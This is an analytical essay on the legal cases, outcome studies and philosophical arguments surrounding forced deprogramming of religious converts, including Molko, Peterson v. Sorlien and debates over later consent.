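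Both sued the church for fraud. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*, a judge dismissed the suit in 1985, and an appeal court agreed that analysing the church's recruiting would require a forbidden inquiry into its doctrine. The California Supreme Court revived most of the case by six votes to one in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn*, with Mosk (1988) writing for the majority.

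The parties disputed whether Molko and Leal had relied on the lies. For the sake of argument, the church admitted that its members had lied to recruit them, but it pointed out that both had learned its name before they formally joined. They replied that by then the church had brainwashed them and they could no longer refuse to join. This is Delgado's argument that recruits never have knowledge and capacity at the same time. Mosk did not decide whether it was true. He noted that experts disagreed about brainwashing and that some judges had recognised it, as in the Minnesota case of Peterson v. Sorlien, and he held that a jury should decide what had happened to Molko and Leal.

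Mosk thought Katz was rightly decided but different from Molko and Leal's fraud suit. The orders in Katz would have let parents remove believers from a community they said they wanted and subject them to a programme designed to destroy their beliefs, whereas a fraud suit by a former member doesn't remove anyone from a church. The judges in Katz also had to question the stated faith of people who still professed it, while Molko and Leal agreed that their former beliefs had been sincere. They objected to the church's practice of hiding its name to bring outsiders into a highly controlled setting, and Mosk held that the state may regulate such conduct.

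He then had to show that no gentler remedy would work, because the US Supreme Court's rulings at that time required this when a law burdened religious conduct. He considered three alternatives:

- A crime of brainwashing might put church members in jail.
- Authority for relatives to deprogramme believers would raise all the problems of Katz.
- A duty to obtain informed consent before trying to convert anyone, which Delgado had proposed, would force churches to publish particular facts about themselves.

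Recruiters could avoid liability for fraud simply by not lying. Mosk saw this as a small burden on the church, since it could still preach, raise money and recruit under its own name.

His distinction is convincing about the remedy but weaker about the question a jury would have to answer. If Molko could still think for himself on the twelfth day, he chose to stay after hearing the truth. The fraud then mainly explains how he spent his first twelve days, and explains much less about his later gift and membership. To recover for those, he had to persuade a jury that coercive persuasion, and not a free decision, had kept him in the church, which is very close to the question Sims thought a court should not ask.

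Carl Anderson, the dissenting judge, made much the same point, drawing on the plaintiffs' testimony. Molko had wanted to leave on his second day, but other members persuaded him to stay. He had threatened to hit a member who was following him. After he learned the church's name, he talked it over with a friend, and he still doubted that Moon was the Messiah. Anderson concluded that Molko had kept his judgement and that his conversion, not the original lie, was the immediate cause of any harm. These facts count strongly against the idea that recruits became robots, but they don't rule out milder damage to judgement. Most of the evidence on both sides came from two people whom deprogrammers had persuaded to reject the church.

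Mosk was less careful about the danger than about the law. He wrote that many people who undergo coercive persuasion without their knowledge develop serious disorders, up to schizophrenia and suicide. He cited Delgado's 1977 article, whose evidence Anthony had criticised. The lie was wrong whether or not these claims are true, because someone who asks twice whether a group is religious is entitled to a true answer even if the group would do her no harm.

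The ruling let converts sue the people who had deceived them, but it rejected Leal's claim of false imprisonment. Leal claimed that the church had imprisoned her because she had come to believe that her family would be damned if she left. She admitted that no one had physically restrained or threatened her, and Mosk held that the Constitution protects warnings of divine punishment. He also let the church pursue a federal civil rights claim against Neil Maxwell, whom it accused of kidnapping and deprogramming Molko.

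### The limit in the George case

Robin George ran away from home in 1974, at 15, and lived in Hare Krishna temples for about a year. Members at several temples hid her while her parents searched. She and her mother later sued, claiming that the movement had brainwashed her. Jayadvaita Swami recalls in *Case Settled Temples Free*, an article in the movement's magazine, that a jury awarded them $32 million and that the trial judge cut this to about $9 million.

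In 1989 an appeal court threw out Robin's claim of false imprisonment. She had not shown force or a threat of force, she was legally old enough to consent to going, and she had no evidence that the movement had deceived her. Molko did not help her, because the plaintiffs in that case alleged that they had been lied to about who was recruiting them, whereas Robin had known whom she was joining. Without deception, her brainwashing claim amounted to an objection to the movement's religious practices. The court upheld some other claims, including her mother's, and reduced the award to $2.9 million.

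The California Supreme Court let this result stand but barred other courts from using it as precedent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Lets Stand Ruling Reducing Krishna Penalty*. The limit therefore bound only the parties, though it follows naturally from Mosk's emphasis on deception. The Los Angeles Times' *Hare Krishnas Seek Retrial in ’83 George Case* reported that in March 1991 the US Supreme Court sent the case back for reconsideration. The two sides eventually settled the case on secret terms.

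The case is a poor guide to adult converts because George was 15, and parents have a right to know where a 15-year-old is. It does show that damages can burden a religion far more than Mosk suggested, since people who deceived nobody can lose their places of worship. In the Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules*, a spokesman for the movement said that the earlier award of $9.7 million would have forced it to sell six temples.

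### France and Japan

France has chosen the criminal remedy that Mosk rejected as more burdensome. A 2001 law punished people who abused someone in a state of psychological subjection. A law of May 2024 made it a crime to put or keep someone in that state, but only if the subjection seriously damages the person's health or leads her to do, or fail to do, something that seriously harms her. The basic penalty is up to three years in prison and a fine of €375,000.

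The French offence requires harm, so it is narrower than a ban on brainwashing. But prosecutors can act without a complaint from the believer, so a court might have to decide whether a member who says she is content is really in subjection. That would raise Sims's question again, although a conviction would punish the person who controlled her rather than give her relatives custody of her.

Japan acted mainly through the law on money and legal status. In July 2022 a man whose mother had given ruinous sums to the Unification Church shot and killed former prime minister Shinzo Abe, whom he associated with the church. A law passed that December lets donors cancel gifts that a group obtained through certain kinds of improper pressure. It also lets a donor's spouse or child recover some of the money to cover support the donor owes them, but it gives no one control over the believer.

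In July 2024 Japan's Supreme Court ruled on the case of a woman who had given the church more than 100 million yen. At 86 she had signed a promise never to ask for the money back, and doctors diagnosed her with dementia within about a year. The court held the promise invalid and ordered a lower court to reconsider how the church had obtained the gifts. Besides her faith, the judges could assess her age, her condition and the one-sided terms of the promise.

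The Japanese government asked the Tokyo District Court in October 2023 to dissolve the church as a religious corporation. The court did so in March 2025, after finding that the church's methods of soliciting donations had cost about 1,500 people some 20 billion yen. The church appealed. Japanese courts had previously dissolved religious corporations on such grounds only after their leaders committed crimes, but this order relied on violations of civil law. Dissolution removes a group's legal status and tax exemption, but its members may still meet and worship.

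## Restoration or replacement: what happened to the people deprogrammed

Even if a judge found a convert incapable and believed that coercive persuasion was the cause, handing her over to deprogrammers would make sense only if the premise that they could restore her judgement were true.

Most researchers measured whether the convert stayed away from the group, which was easier than measuring whether she had recovered her judgement. This is a poor substitute, since a person can leave a group without recovering her judgement.

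### How many stayed away

Deprogrammers usually put their success rate at 75 to 85 per cent, according to Dubrow-Eichel. In 1982 Michael Langone tried to check such claims with a questionnaire in The Advisor, a newspaper about new religious movements. About 1,500 parents of converts received the paper. Ninety-four replied, and 62 of them had arranged a forced deprogramming, which took 8.5 days on average. Afterwards 23 of the 62 converts (37 per cent) went back to their groups, but six of them later left on their own. The other 39 (63 per cent) had not gone back, so 45 (73 per cent) were out of their groups when their parents replied.

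Only about 6 per cent of the parents who received the newspaper, The Advisor, answered the survey, and nobody questioned the converts. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear. Ten of the 62 deprogrammings had led to lawsuits, which Langone thought was far above the usual rate. Converts who return to their group are probably more likely to sue, so failures may have been overrepresented in the survey. But parents who had failed and given up may have stopped reading The Advisor, which would have caused the survey to miss failures.

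Mike Kropveld's informal count in Montreal was almost the same, with eight returns in 23 deprogrammings (35 per cent). Dubrow-Eichel and his colleagues counted ten successes in 15 cases of their own, though some of these were exit counselling. All three counts came from people who worked with the parents' movement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent counts would be.

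The sociologist David Bromley, a critic of deprogramming, compiled a much larger set of cases. Kent and Swanson (2017), in *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members*, report that he identified 397 coercive deprogrammings of Unification Church members between January 1973 and July 1986. Langone later gave the success rate in Bromley's study as about 60 per cent. Anson Shupe, Bromley's frequent co-author, writes in an encyclopedia entry that Bromley drew the cases from press reports and internal organisational documents. Both kinds of record probably miss some successes, because reporters have nothing to report when a convert goes home and says nothing.

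According to Shupe, most of Bromley's successful cases involved people who had only just joined or were already starting to leave. Ungerleider and Wellisch's 1979 study, *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, also found that time in the group differed significantly between its four sets of subjects, which included people who had left after a deprogramming and people who had gone back after one. A deprogrammer could explain this by saying that many conditions are easier to treat early. But someone who is already starting to leave has begun to judge the group for herself, so a deprogramming may have hurried her departure without restoring anything.

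Researchers also had to decide how long after a deprogramming to judge whether it had succeeded. Ted Patrick deprogrammed Linda Epstein, a 19-year-old Hare Krishna devotee, in a Toronto hotel room in March 1975. After three nights she signed a prepared statement saying that she would have killed her parents if the movement's leaders had ordered it. Researchers surveying outcomes that summer would have counted her as a success, but in late December she rejoined the movement and swore that she did so "through [her] own volition". She said she had signed the statement under duress and that it had never reflected her feelings.

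Her later account may not be the whole truth either, since duress in March does not easily explain why she stayed away from the movement for nine months. Each time, she spoke in front of people who wanted to hear what she said. In the prepared statement she signed, she renounced the group and also asked the authorities to remove her if the movement ever kidnapped her back, "physically or psychologically", whatever she might say at the time, because she would not be acting of her own free will. If three nights had restored her judgement, it was odd to have her ask the police to ignore it later.

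### The comparison with voluntary exit

A success rate means little unless we know how many of the same people would have left anyway. The best-known baseline comes from Barker's workshop figures, in which 10 per cent of guests joined and 4 per cent were still members after two years. About 60 per cent of those who joined had left by then, or about half if only 8 per cent joined.

Barker's 60 per cent and Langone's 63 per cent measure different things, so comparing them does not show that parents might as well have waited, as critics of deprogramming could argue. Nor does it show that deprogrammers achieved in about a week what otherwise took two years, as they could reply.

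Barker started counting when a person joined, and many people leave a demanding group in the first weeks or months. Deprogrammers rarely saw those people, because it took parents time to become alarmed, find a deprogrammer and raise the money. The former members in Langone's survey had spent an average of 28 months in their groups, longer than Barker's whole follow-up. Someone who has already stayed that long is probably less likely to leave in the next two years than a newcomer. Barker's figure is therefore probably too high a baseline for the converts Langone surveyed.

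Selection may have made deprogramming look more effective than it was. If deprogrammers succeeded mainly with people who were already leaving, as Bromley found, many of those people would have left anyway. Parents may also have tried deprogramming more often when they still had enough contact with their child to arrange a visit, and those children may have been easier to persuade to leave.

The baseline also varies by group and country. James Beckford, a British sociologist, estimated that about 75 per cent of the Unification Church's recruits in Britain left within a year. In Galanter's small American study, only about a third of those who joined had left after a year or so. In Langone's survey, none of the 11 converts in the Divine Light Mission, which followed a young Indian guru, had left voluntarily.

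Measuring the effect of deprogramming requires knowing what share of the seized converts would have been out by the time of the survey if nobody had seized them. If it was 30 per cent, deprogramming raised the number who were out by 43 in every 100, from 30 to 73. If it was 60 per cent, the gain was 13. If it was above 73 per cent, deprogramming kept more people in than it got out. This last possibility is conceivable. Langone thought that some converts who would leave after respectful counselling would instead remain in the group, out of anger, if their parents had them seized, and one parent told him that the group had treated her son as a hero for resisting.

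Langone's own survey allows a rough comparison. Of the 32 converts who had not been forcibly deprogrammed, 16 had left voluntarily, and his percentages imply that about four more had left in some other way. About 20 of the 32 (63 per cent) had therefore left, compared with 73 per cent of those whom deprogrammers had seized. With so few people, a ten-point gap could easily be chance. The comparison is also unfair to the deprogrammers, because families had no need to hire one for a convert who soon left, so the quick leavers all count among those who were not seized.

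Langone wrote that his data showed an association and not a cause, that many converts left without force, and that parents should think very carefully before choosing it. He was critical of the groups, which makes his caution more persuasive.

### Recovery after leaving

Researchers also disagreed about how people fared after leaving their groups. In Conway and Siegelman's survey, former members who had been deprogrammed took an average of 14 months to recover, compared with 24 months for the others, and reported less than half as many long-term effects. A later analysis of 353 of the respondents found less depression, insomnia, guilt and fear of the group among the deprogrammed.

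This is roughly what one would expect to see if deprogramming repairs a damaged mind. But the survey could reach only former members, so it left out everyone who returned to the group after a deprogramming. It compared people whose deprogramming had succeeded with voluntary leavers who had come into contact with the parents' network. Langone notes in *Research on Destructive Cults* that such samples contain too many deprogrammed people. They made up about 70 per cent of this sample, against 13 per cent in his later survey of about 300 former members of 101 groups. People who had left on their own and were doing well had little reason to contact the network, so the voluntary leavers in Conway and Siegelman's survey were probably worse off than most.

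Deprogrammed people also got more help. Many went on to a rehabilitation house, met others who had left the same group, and had parents willing to spend thousands of dollars on them. Any of these might shorten a recovery. Dubrow-Eichel reports a similar contrast among his own therapy clients. He found that those who had left without a deprogramming were more confused about their ambivalence and more easily drawn to other manipulative groups. But his clients may not be typical, because people who leave a group and feel fine don't usually see a therapist.

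James Lewis and Bromley reached nearly the opposite result in 1987. They asked 154 former members about seven symptoms that Conway and Siegelman had listed, including nightmares, memory loss, hallucinations and "floating". The results varied greatly with how people had left:

| How they left | Number of people | Reported at least one symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Without any counselling | 89 | 27% |
| After voluntary exit counselling | 29 | 76% |
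| After deprogramming | 36 | 89% |

Coercion may well be traumatic, but these figures, often taken to show that it is, are only weak evidence. As the middle row shows, people who were free to walk out of their counselling reported symptoms almost as often as people who were not, and in samples this small the difference between 76 and 89 per cent could be chance. The large difference is between people who had no counselling and everyone else. We can't tell from the survey whether counsellors and deprogrammers taught people to expect these symptoms and recognise them in themselves, or whether people who were already in distress sought help or had relatives who sought it for them.

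The two studies also measured somewhat different things. One recorded how long people took to recover, and the other recorded whether they had reported particular symptoms. A person could have more symptoms and still recover sooner. But Conway and Siegelman's claim about long-term effects conflicts with Lewis and Bromley's results, and the difference between the samples is probably enough to explain it.

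Interviews with people who had left voluntarily suggest that the distress was real but usually temporary. Of the 45 interviewed by the sociologist Stuart Wright, 40 per cent described some difficulty in their first year out, but 89 per cent had settled back into ordinary life within two years. Beckford's interviewees described confusion, shame and listlessness that often lasted six months or more. Most of those who had not been deprogrammed also described floating, so deprogramming cannot have caused their symptoms.

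Former members also do not seem to have been acting a part. In an unpublished 1996 study, Aronoff and Lynn gave psychological tests to 45 former members in treatment and to 58 students asked to pretend to be former members. The students exaggerated, scoring worse than the real former members on most measures, but the former members were still more depressed than ordinary students. This counts against deliberate faking, but a person can be depressed and still have learned from someone else what to blame for it.

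Saul Levine, a psychiatrist who studied more than 400 members of 15 groups, worried that deprogramming could leave people with lasting self-doubt. If a deprogrammer convinces someone that the most serious decision of her life was not really hers, and that she could not tell at the time, she has a reason to distrust her later decisions too, including her decision to believe the deprogrammer.

In Langone's later survey, 72 per cent of former members reported low self-confidence after leaving. The survey does not show that deprogramming was the main reason, since more than 200 people reported low self-confidence and only about 40 of all respondents had been deprogrammed. Life in the group could have the same effect, as Metz argued about members who stop seeing themselves as competent to decide anything. If so, a deprogrammer who tells a convert that she could not think for herself risks confirming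 what the group had taught her.

### Who came to believe they had been brainwashed

Researchers found that people who had been deprogrammed differed in their conclusions from people who had recovered their judgement alone. The two groups should not differ greatly if deprogramming only restores judgement. Wright asked 45 people who had voluntarily left the Unification Church, the Hare Krishnas or the Children of God to choose the answer that best described how they now felt. Two-thirds chose "wiser for the experience", 9 per cent chose "duped/brainwashed" and 7 per cent chose "angry".

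Wright concluded that 91 per cent of the former members he interviewed thought they had taken part entirely voluntarily. He seems to have got this figure by counting everyone who did not choose "duped/brainwashed", which is too broad. Someone who chose "angry" may have been angry about being manipulated, and Wright noticed that a few of those who felt "wiser" regarded joining as a mistake. He found his subjects through posters, newspaper advertisements and their acquaintances, so they may not have been typical. He interviewed nobody who had been deprogrammed, so his study alone cannot show how deprogrammed people differ from other former members.

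Trudy Solomon argued in 1981 that the parents' movement acted as a reference group (one whose attitudes a person adopts as a standard) for former Unification Church members. She thought this was true whether they had sought it out or met it through a deprogramming. Lewis's *Reconstructing the “Cult” Experience* (1986) relates former members' attitudes to how they had left and whom they had mixed with afterwards. In *Post-Involvement Attitudes*, which looks back on his 1980s papers, he reports a high correlation between negative, stereotyped views of a group and exposure to the movement against such groups. He later collected more limited data from former members of two other groups and found their attitudes generally positive.

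Solomon's critics, including Langone, argued that people who already disliked their group may have been the ones who sought out the parents' movement, in which case the attitude came before the contact. They also argued that the movement may have helped people notice things that were true. The first argument is weaker for converts who met the movement only because it had seized them, though even among these, those who stayed out were the ones its arguments had persuaded.

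The second reply is good. A patient may learn from a doctor that her tiredness is anaemia, and using the doctor's word doesn't make the diagnosis false. Voluntary leavers may have avoided the word "brainwashed" because they had experienced nothing of the kind, or because nobody had suggested the idea to them. The sociologist Marybeth Ayella, whom Kent and Swanson quote, argued that the people around current and former members shape their stories, and former members include those who left voluntarily.

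Kent and Swanson complain that some sociologists went from doubting former members to ignoring them. In 1979 Bromley, Shupe and a colleague wrote that it was "not of importance" whether former members' atrocity stories were true. Kent and Swanson answer with the case of Ann-Eliza Young, who left her husband, the Mormon leader Brigham Young, and published an angry book about Mormonism in 1875. Modern historians have confirmed much of it, including her account of an 1856 migration in which at least 220 people died pulling handcarts to Utah. The example is fair, although Kent had a personal stake in the argument because Lewis had once tried to stop a journal from publishing a paper in which Kent used former members' testimony.

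It also suggests giving more weight to what deprogrammed people said had happened than to their explanations of why. They could often know firsthand that a leader took their wages or told them to lie to donors, and other evidence could confirm it. They were much less able to know that a process had disabled their judgement, because that is a theory about causes, and deprogrammers had usually taught it to them.

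### Ken's five days

The best record of how this teaching happened is Dubrow-Eichel's account of Ken, the Hare Krishna devotee whose deprogramming he observed in 1984. Ken was 22, came from a Jewish family in Philadelphia, and had been a full-time devotee for three years. For most of the first two days, the team compared what the movement claimed with what it did, starting with its activities and leaders and then its doctrine. Ken renounced the movement on the second evening. The team didn't begin to teach him about coercive persuasion until the next day, using Lifton's chapter on totalism.

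Ken had already decided to leave when he learned the theory that his mind had not been free. The theory therefore did not persuade him to leave, but it did give him an explanation of why he had stayed.

Some of what happened looks like restoration. Ken arrived with doubts he had been suppressing. He at first denied raising money illegally and later admitted it. When he said he had cheated someone, Greg, a deprogrammer who had also been a devotee, asked whether he would have done that before he joined. Ken said no. Greg was appealing to a standard Ken already held, and Ken could see for himself that he had broken it. The team rarely demanded obedience. Ken said his mind was "racing", and by the end he was working things out without help.

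Other parts look more like recruitment. Dubrow-Eichel thought the deprogrammers were immensely likeable and charismatic, and believed that Ken's growing attachment to them helped change his mind. They deliberately talked about "Krishnas" as though Ken were not one. One member of the team spoke of keeping Ken's tension at a useful level. The leader, Curt, kept testing Ken's sincerity, which Dubrow-Eichel thought made joining the successfully deprogrammed seem more valuable. The team also got Ken to stop chanting temporarily, and in the later sessions challenged his remaining Krishna vocabulary and asked him to prove that reincarnation was real.

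A critic could match much of this to Schein's stages of unfreezing, changing and refreezing. Dubrow-Eichel answers that the deprogrammers' friendliness, unlike the movements' "love bombing", was not deceptive. That difference is important, and so is the fact that the deprogrammers gave reasons Ken could check against his own memory. But friendly people also gave Nina arguments on her retreat. If an argument can change someone's mind honestly even though she likes the person making it, then Nina's liking for her hosts does not show that her conversion was not her own.

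Afterwards Ken spent two weeks in a rehabilitation centre in Iowa and then about a year helping with other deprogrammings. This move from working for one cause to working for its opponents is Buford's fifth stage, and it is the strongest support for calling his deprogramming a second conversion. But he later drifted out of the work, drove an ambulance and took up photography again, his first choice of career. He changed his name to one with strong Jewish connotations but, as far as Dubrow-Eichel knew, did not go back to practising Judaism. The case for a second conversion would therefore have looked stronger at a six-month follow-up than at one several years later.

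We can't infer from Ken's case how others fared. His deprogramming was far milder than the one Walter Taylor described, and Dubrow-Eichel was looking for a case that would run from beginning to end. He had watched another deprogramming a few months earlier, but the team stopped it when the convert turned out to be psychotic.

### What would tell the two apart

People would leave the group, criticise it and thank the deprogrammer whether deprogramming had restored their earlier values or converted them a second time. Most researchers recorded only these outcomes, so their results fit either explanation. Outcomes that would differ between restoration and a second conversion would be better evidence.

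If deprogramming only restores people's judgement, they should reach different conclusions. Some should reject everything, some should keep the faith but leave the organisation, and a few should hear the whole case against the group and calmly decide to return. Deprogrammers counted every return as a failure, and parents mostly blamed poor security or the deprogrammers' lack of psychiatric skill. Yet if the purpose was to restore the convert's judgement, some of the returns may have been successes. Nobody recorded how many of Langone's 23 had listened and disagreed, and how many had only pretended to agree until they could escape.

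If deprogramming restores a person's judgement, she should be able to apply it to the deprogrammers' claims too. An interviewer could ask a former member what was good about the group, what the deprogrammers got wrong, and what would persuade her that she had joined freely after all. Being able to think about these questions without finding them threatening would suggest that her judgement had been restored. It would also help to ask converts similar questions before anyone intervened. If a convert could already describe her critics' case fairly, her judgement needed little restoring. If that same convert could no longer describe the group's case fairly afterwards, the deprogramming had made her judgement worse.

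Researchers would have to repeat the interviews over several years, especially after people had lost touch with the parents' movement. If people's belief that they had been brainwashed faded as that contact ended, that would suggest they had picked it up from the movement. If the belief lasted, and letters or other witnesses could confirm the events it was based on, it would deserve more weight. A fair study would also need a comparison group. It could use converts who had belonged to the same group for about as long, but whose parents had planned a deprogramming that fell through for an unrelated reason, such as a cancelled visit. The interviewers should not know who had been seized.

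No one did such a study while deprogramming was common, and no one could ethically arrange one now, but part of it is still possible. Most converts of the 1970s and early 1980s joined at about 20 and are now in their sixties or early seventies. A researcher could use old court files and press reports to trace those who were deprogrammed, including any who returned to the group, and ask what they now think of the group, the deprogrammers and the person they were at 20.

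## Later endorsement: whether thanks afterwards can justify force

Some people seized by deprogrammers later said they were glad of it. According to the argument from later endorsement, their approval justifies the force. Minnesota's highest court came close to accepting this argument in 1980, in a case brought by a woman who had seemed content for nearly two weeks with the people she later sued.

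### Susan Peterson's sixteen days

Susan Jungclaus Peterson grew up on a Minnesota farm and finished second in her high school class. According to the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Peterson v. Sorlien* (1980), she joined The Way in her first year at college, later sold the car her father had given her, and worked as a waitress to pay her contributions. Her parents found her pale, irritable and distant. They read about such groups, talked to former members, and concluded that The Way had psychological control of her.

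On 24 May 1976, when she was 21, her father, Norman Jungclaus, and her former minister, Paul Sorlien, collected her at the end of term. Instead of taking her home, they drove to a house in Minneapolis where a deprogrammer named Kathy Mills was waiting. Her father took her to a basement bedroom as she kicked and screamed. She curled up on the bed, plugged her ears, cried, and begged several people to let her go. This went on until three in the morning. She once rushed at her father, who held her arms from behind for perhaps half an hour. She testified that Mills told her papers were ready to commit her to a state hospital if she kept refusing to cooperate.

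By Wednesday her manner had changed completely. She was friendly, and she slept upstairs that night. Over the next few days she read, talked with her father, went roller-skating, and played softball in a park within sight of two police officers. She then flew to Ohio with a former member and stayed for a week. While there, she went for walks alone, did business at a bank, and met an FBI agent who wanted to make sure she was safe. She did not complain to any of them. Her fiancé, who was still in The Way, played her its songs over the telephone and begged her to come back, but she said she wanted to get him out.

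She returned to Minneapolis on 9 June. Her parents asked her to sign an agreement releasing them from liability. She refused, stepped outside with a puppy she had bought in Ohio, and signalled to a passing police car. She soon rejoined her fiancé at The Way's headquarters, and she sued.

The jury ordered Mills and the owner of the house to pay a total of $10,000 in punitive damages for deliberately causing Peterson emotional distress. But it cleared her parents and the other defendants of false imprisonment, and she appealed.

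### Consent as "a function of time"

Chief Justice Sheran, writing for the majority, found the last 13 days easy to decide because Peterson could have walked away or told a policeman. The first three were harder because she had spent much of that time crying and pleading to leave. Sheran interpreted her refusals in light of her later behavior. According to the defendants' evidence, The Way's methods had given her a temporary new identity and impaired her ability to consent, and after three days she seemed "like her old self". Sheran therefore treated her consent as "a function of time" and held that her "subsequent affirmation" of the defendants' actions was decisive.

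Sheran's rule protected parents, and people acting for them, if they were convinced that an adult child's judgement was impaired and reasonably believed that the group was a religious or pseudo-religious cult. The child also had to assent "at some juncture". He added that consent would have counted for less outside a family, and that the court was not recommending that parents take matters into their own hands.

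He could have upheld the verdict for the parents without any theory of consent. Peterson wanted only nominal damages from them, and the court did not overturn verdicts merely to award nominal damages. He also had to view the evidence in the defendants' favour because they had won on this claim at trial. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that The Way had disabled her judgement.

A more basic problem with the reasoning is that if consent can change over time, it has to be assessed at each time. Peterson objected in the basement, seemed content in the park, and objected again when she saw the police car. Sheran gave the middle period authority over the other two on the ground that Peterson was then like her old self, but whether deprogramming had restored her old self was the point in dispute. Even in that period, she did not clearly affirm the first three days. Playing softball did not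 show that she approved of them, and she refused when her parents asked her to sign the release excusing what they had done.

In dissent, Justice Wahl wrote that good faith is no defence to false imprisonment, and that the precedents did not support letting later consent "relate back" to an earlier confinement. A Michigan court had said that later consent does not relate back in a case of attempted kidnapping. Sheran had relied on Weiss v. Patrick, in which a federal judge rejected a Unification Church member's claim that deprogrammers had held her when she came home to see her dying mother. Wahl pointed out that the judge had not believed that anyone held her by force. Wahl thought parents were free to try persuasion, but that those who used force took the risk that it would fail and their child would sue.

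Justice Otis agreed with her and objected that the rule let a parent, or a stranger acting for one, decide that an adult's judgement was impaired without asking a professional or a judge. He also objected that the rule's only test of impairment was the adult's zeal for an unorthodox belief. He added that a captive who "assents" may have given in from exhaustion, perhaps only for long enough to regain her composure. Captives could also pretend to consent, as William Eilers did. He won his claim of false imprisonment in *Eilers v. Coy* (1984), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, though his wife, whom the deprogrammers had also seized, never went back to the couple's group.

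### Future-oriented consent and the "thank you" theory

Philosophers and psychiatrists had already been discussing a more general form of the argument. In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, Dworkin described a parent's restrictions on a child as a wager that the child will later see they were wise. He called this future-oriented consent because it depends on what the child will come to welcome, not what the child welcomes now.

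Dworkin did not extend the idea to adults. Some philosophers had argued that coercing an irrational adult does not interfere with his freedom, since it only makes him do what he would do if he were fully rational. Dworkin saw nothing to gain from disguising the interference in this way. Sheran's rule does extend the idea to adults, and it refers to a woman of 21 as a child. It also removes most of the parent's risk in the wager. In Wahl's view, Norman Jungclaus had lost his wager and should have been liable to his daughter, but Sheran's rule protects a parent whose child assents for a few days, even if she later objects.

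The psychiatrist Alan Stone applied a similar idea to mental hospitals in the 1970s. Under what he called the "thank you" theory, doctors may override a patient's refusal if the patient lacks the capacity to refuse and treatment is likely to help. Such a patient would presumably thank them after recovering. The theory requires doctors to establish both conditions first, so it does not support a rescuer who only hopes to be thanked.

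Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argued that consent given afterwards can have the same moral force as consent given beforehand, as long as we do not confuse it with gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and you later learn that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You may be glad he did it and still want him to pay for the bag. For Chwang, consenting afterwards means not minding what someone did, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. By this standard, Peterson never consented to her first three days. Someone who thanks her deprogrammers but thinks they owe her an apology and damages has not consented either.

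Critics had objected that later consent depends too much on luck, because lightning might strike the person before she can give it. Chwang replied that bad luck can also undermine prior consent, as when someone tricks a surgeon into thinking that a patient has agreed. If we excuse the surgeon for acting on a reasonable expectation, we should excuse a rescuer for the same reason. This is a good reply in the case of Mill's bridge, since almost anyone pulled back from it will be happy not to press a complaint. Deprogrammers had much less reason for confidence, because many of the people they seized went back to their groups.

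### Approval that the intervention produces

Chwang discusses a mad scientist who brainwashes people into consenting to whatever he has just done to them. Chwang answers that such consent is worthless because the scientist caused it by bypassing their reason, but he leaves open exactly which causes of consent are legitimate.

That answer protects the general idea of later consent but makes it useless for defending deprogramming. On his account, a convert's approval counts only if deprogramming worked through her own reason. A deprogrammer must therefore prove restoration without relying on her approval before he can appeal to it. The same difficulty arises for any process that changes the values people use to judge it, including the use of an AI system trained on its users' approval.

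A group could also use later approval to defend its recruiting. Nina, for instance, has forgiven the hosts who misled her. If later approval can excuse three days in a basement, it can also excuse a misleading dinner invitation, and Nina's approval has lasted six years, while Peterson's apparent contentment lasted 13 days. Her parents would say that the movement taught her to approve, but the movement would say the same of anyone who thanks a deprogrammer. A sect that sincerely thought unbelief impaired people's judgement could even justify seizing an unbeliever and waiting for assent "at some juncture".

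People may also come to regret an intervention they were once grateful for, and the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff asked what we should say about such cases. Chwang replied that people change their minds before an intervention too, so everyone needs some way of deciding which opinion counts. Feinberg suggested relying on the decision that the person made most voluntarily. This doesn't settle Peterson's case, because she spent her contented days with her parents and former members, soon after they had confined her, and she sued after returning to a group that was paying her lawyers.

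Defenders can respond by counting only lasting approval, given when the person has a fair knowledge of the case against both the group and the deprogrammers and depends on neither. This sensible standard would exclude Peterson's cheerfulness in Ohio, her lawsuit, and the decisions of the three petitioners in Katz who withdrew while in their parents' custody. But such approval comes years too late to guide a rescuer. He could only predict it from how earlier cases turned out, and nobody followed those cases for long enough.

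Even if people reliably approved afterwards, their approval might not be enough to justify the force. Chwang accepts that in sexual matters a person's refusal at the time usually outweighs consent she gives at another time, including the day before. He treats sex as a special case, but religion may be special for similar reasons, since it is hard to think of many things a person has a stronger claim to decide for herself.

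The philosopher Alan Wertheimer made a more modest claim about coercive psychiatric treatment. He thought that a patient's later approval may be evidence that doctors were right not to give the earlier refusal too much weight, though it does not cancel that refusal. One can then ask how strong the evidence is.

### How much evidence thanks provides

Imagine, using invented numbers, that 200 people have been deprogrammed. Deprogramming restored the judgement of 100 of them and merely converted the other 100 a second time, but nobody can tell who is in which group. Suppose 90 per cent of the restored people thank their deprogrammers, and so do 80 per cent of the reconverted people.

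Thanks is then only 1.125 times as likely from a restored person as from one who was converted again (0.90 divided by 0.80). Of the 170 people who give thanks, 90 are restored, or 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent of the whole group. Dworkin thought it better that two men ruin themselves than that one man be unjustly deprived of liberty. Taken literally as a standard of proof, this means a rescuer would need odds of more than 2 to 1 that the person was restored, and thanks raises those odds from 1 to 1 to only 1.125 to 1.

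A lack of thanks would be more informative. Only ten of the thirty people who give none are restored, so the chance that a person has been restored falls to 33 per cent.

Evidence is stronger when the two kinds of people would produce it at very different rates, as they might on the harder tests in this table:

| Invented evidence | Restored people who show it | People converted again who show it | Ratio | Chance of restoration, starting from 50% |
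|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks the deprogrammers within weeks | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| Still approves five years later, out of touch with both sides | 70% | 35% | 2 | 67% |
| Can state the group's case fairly and say what the deprogrammers got wrong | 60% | 15% | 4 | 80% |

Two pieces of evidence can be combined by multiplying their ratios. Someone who passed both of the harder tests would have odds of 8 to 1, or an 89 per cent chance, of having been restored rather than converted again. This holds only if, within each group, passing one test does not make a person more likely to pass the other. In practice the tests would probably overlap, so the true figure would be lower.

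Patrick's tapes of grateful former converts prove little. If he kept only the favourable ones, he could have collected ten whether deprogramming restored people or converted them again. Suppose instead that he had recorded ten people in a row and nine were grateful. That is the typical result if deprogramming always restores people, but it is only about 1.4 times as likely in that case as it would be if deprogramming always converted them again.

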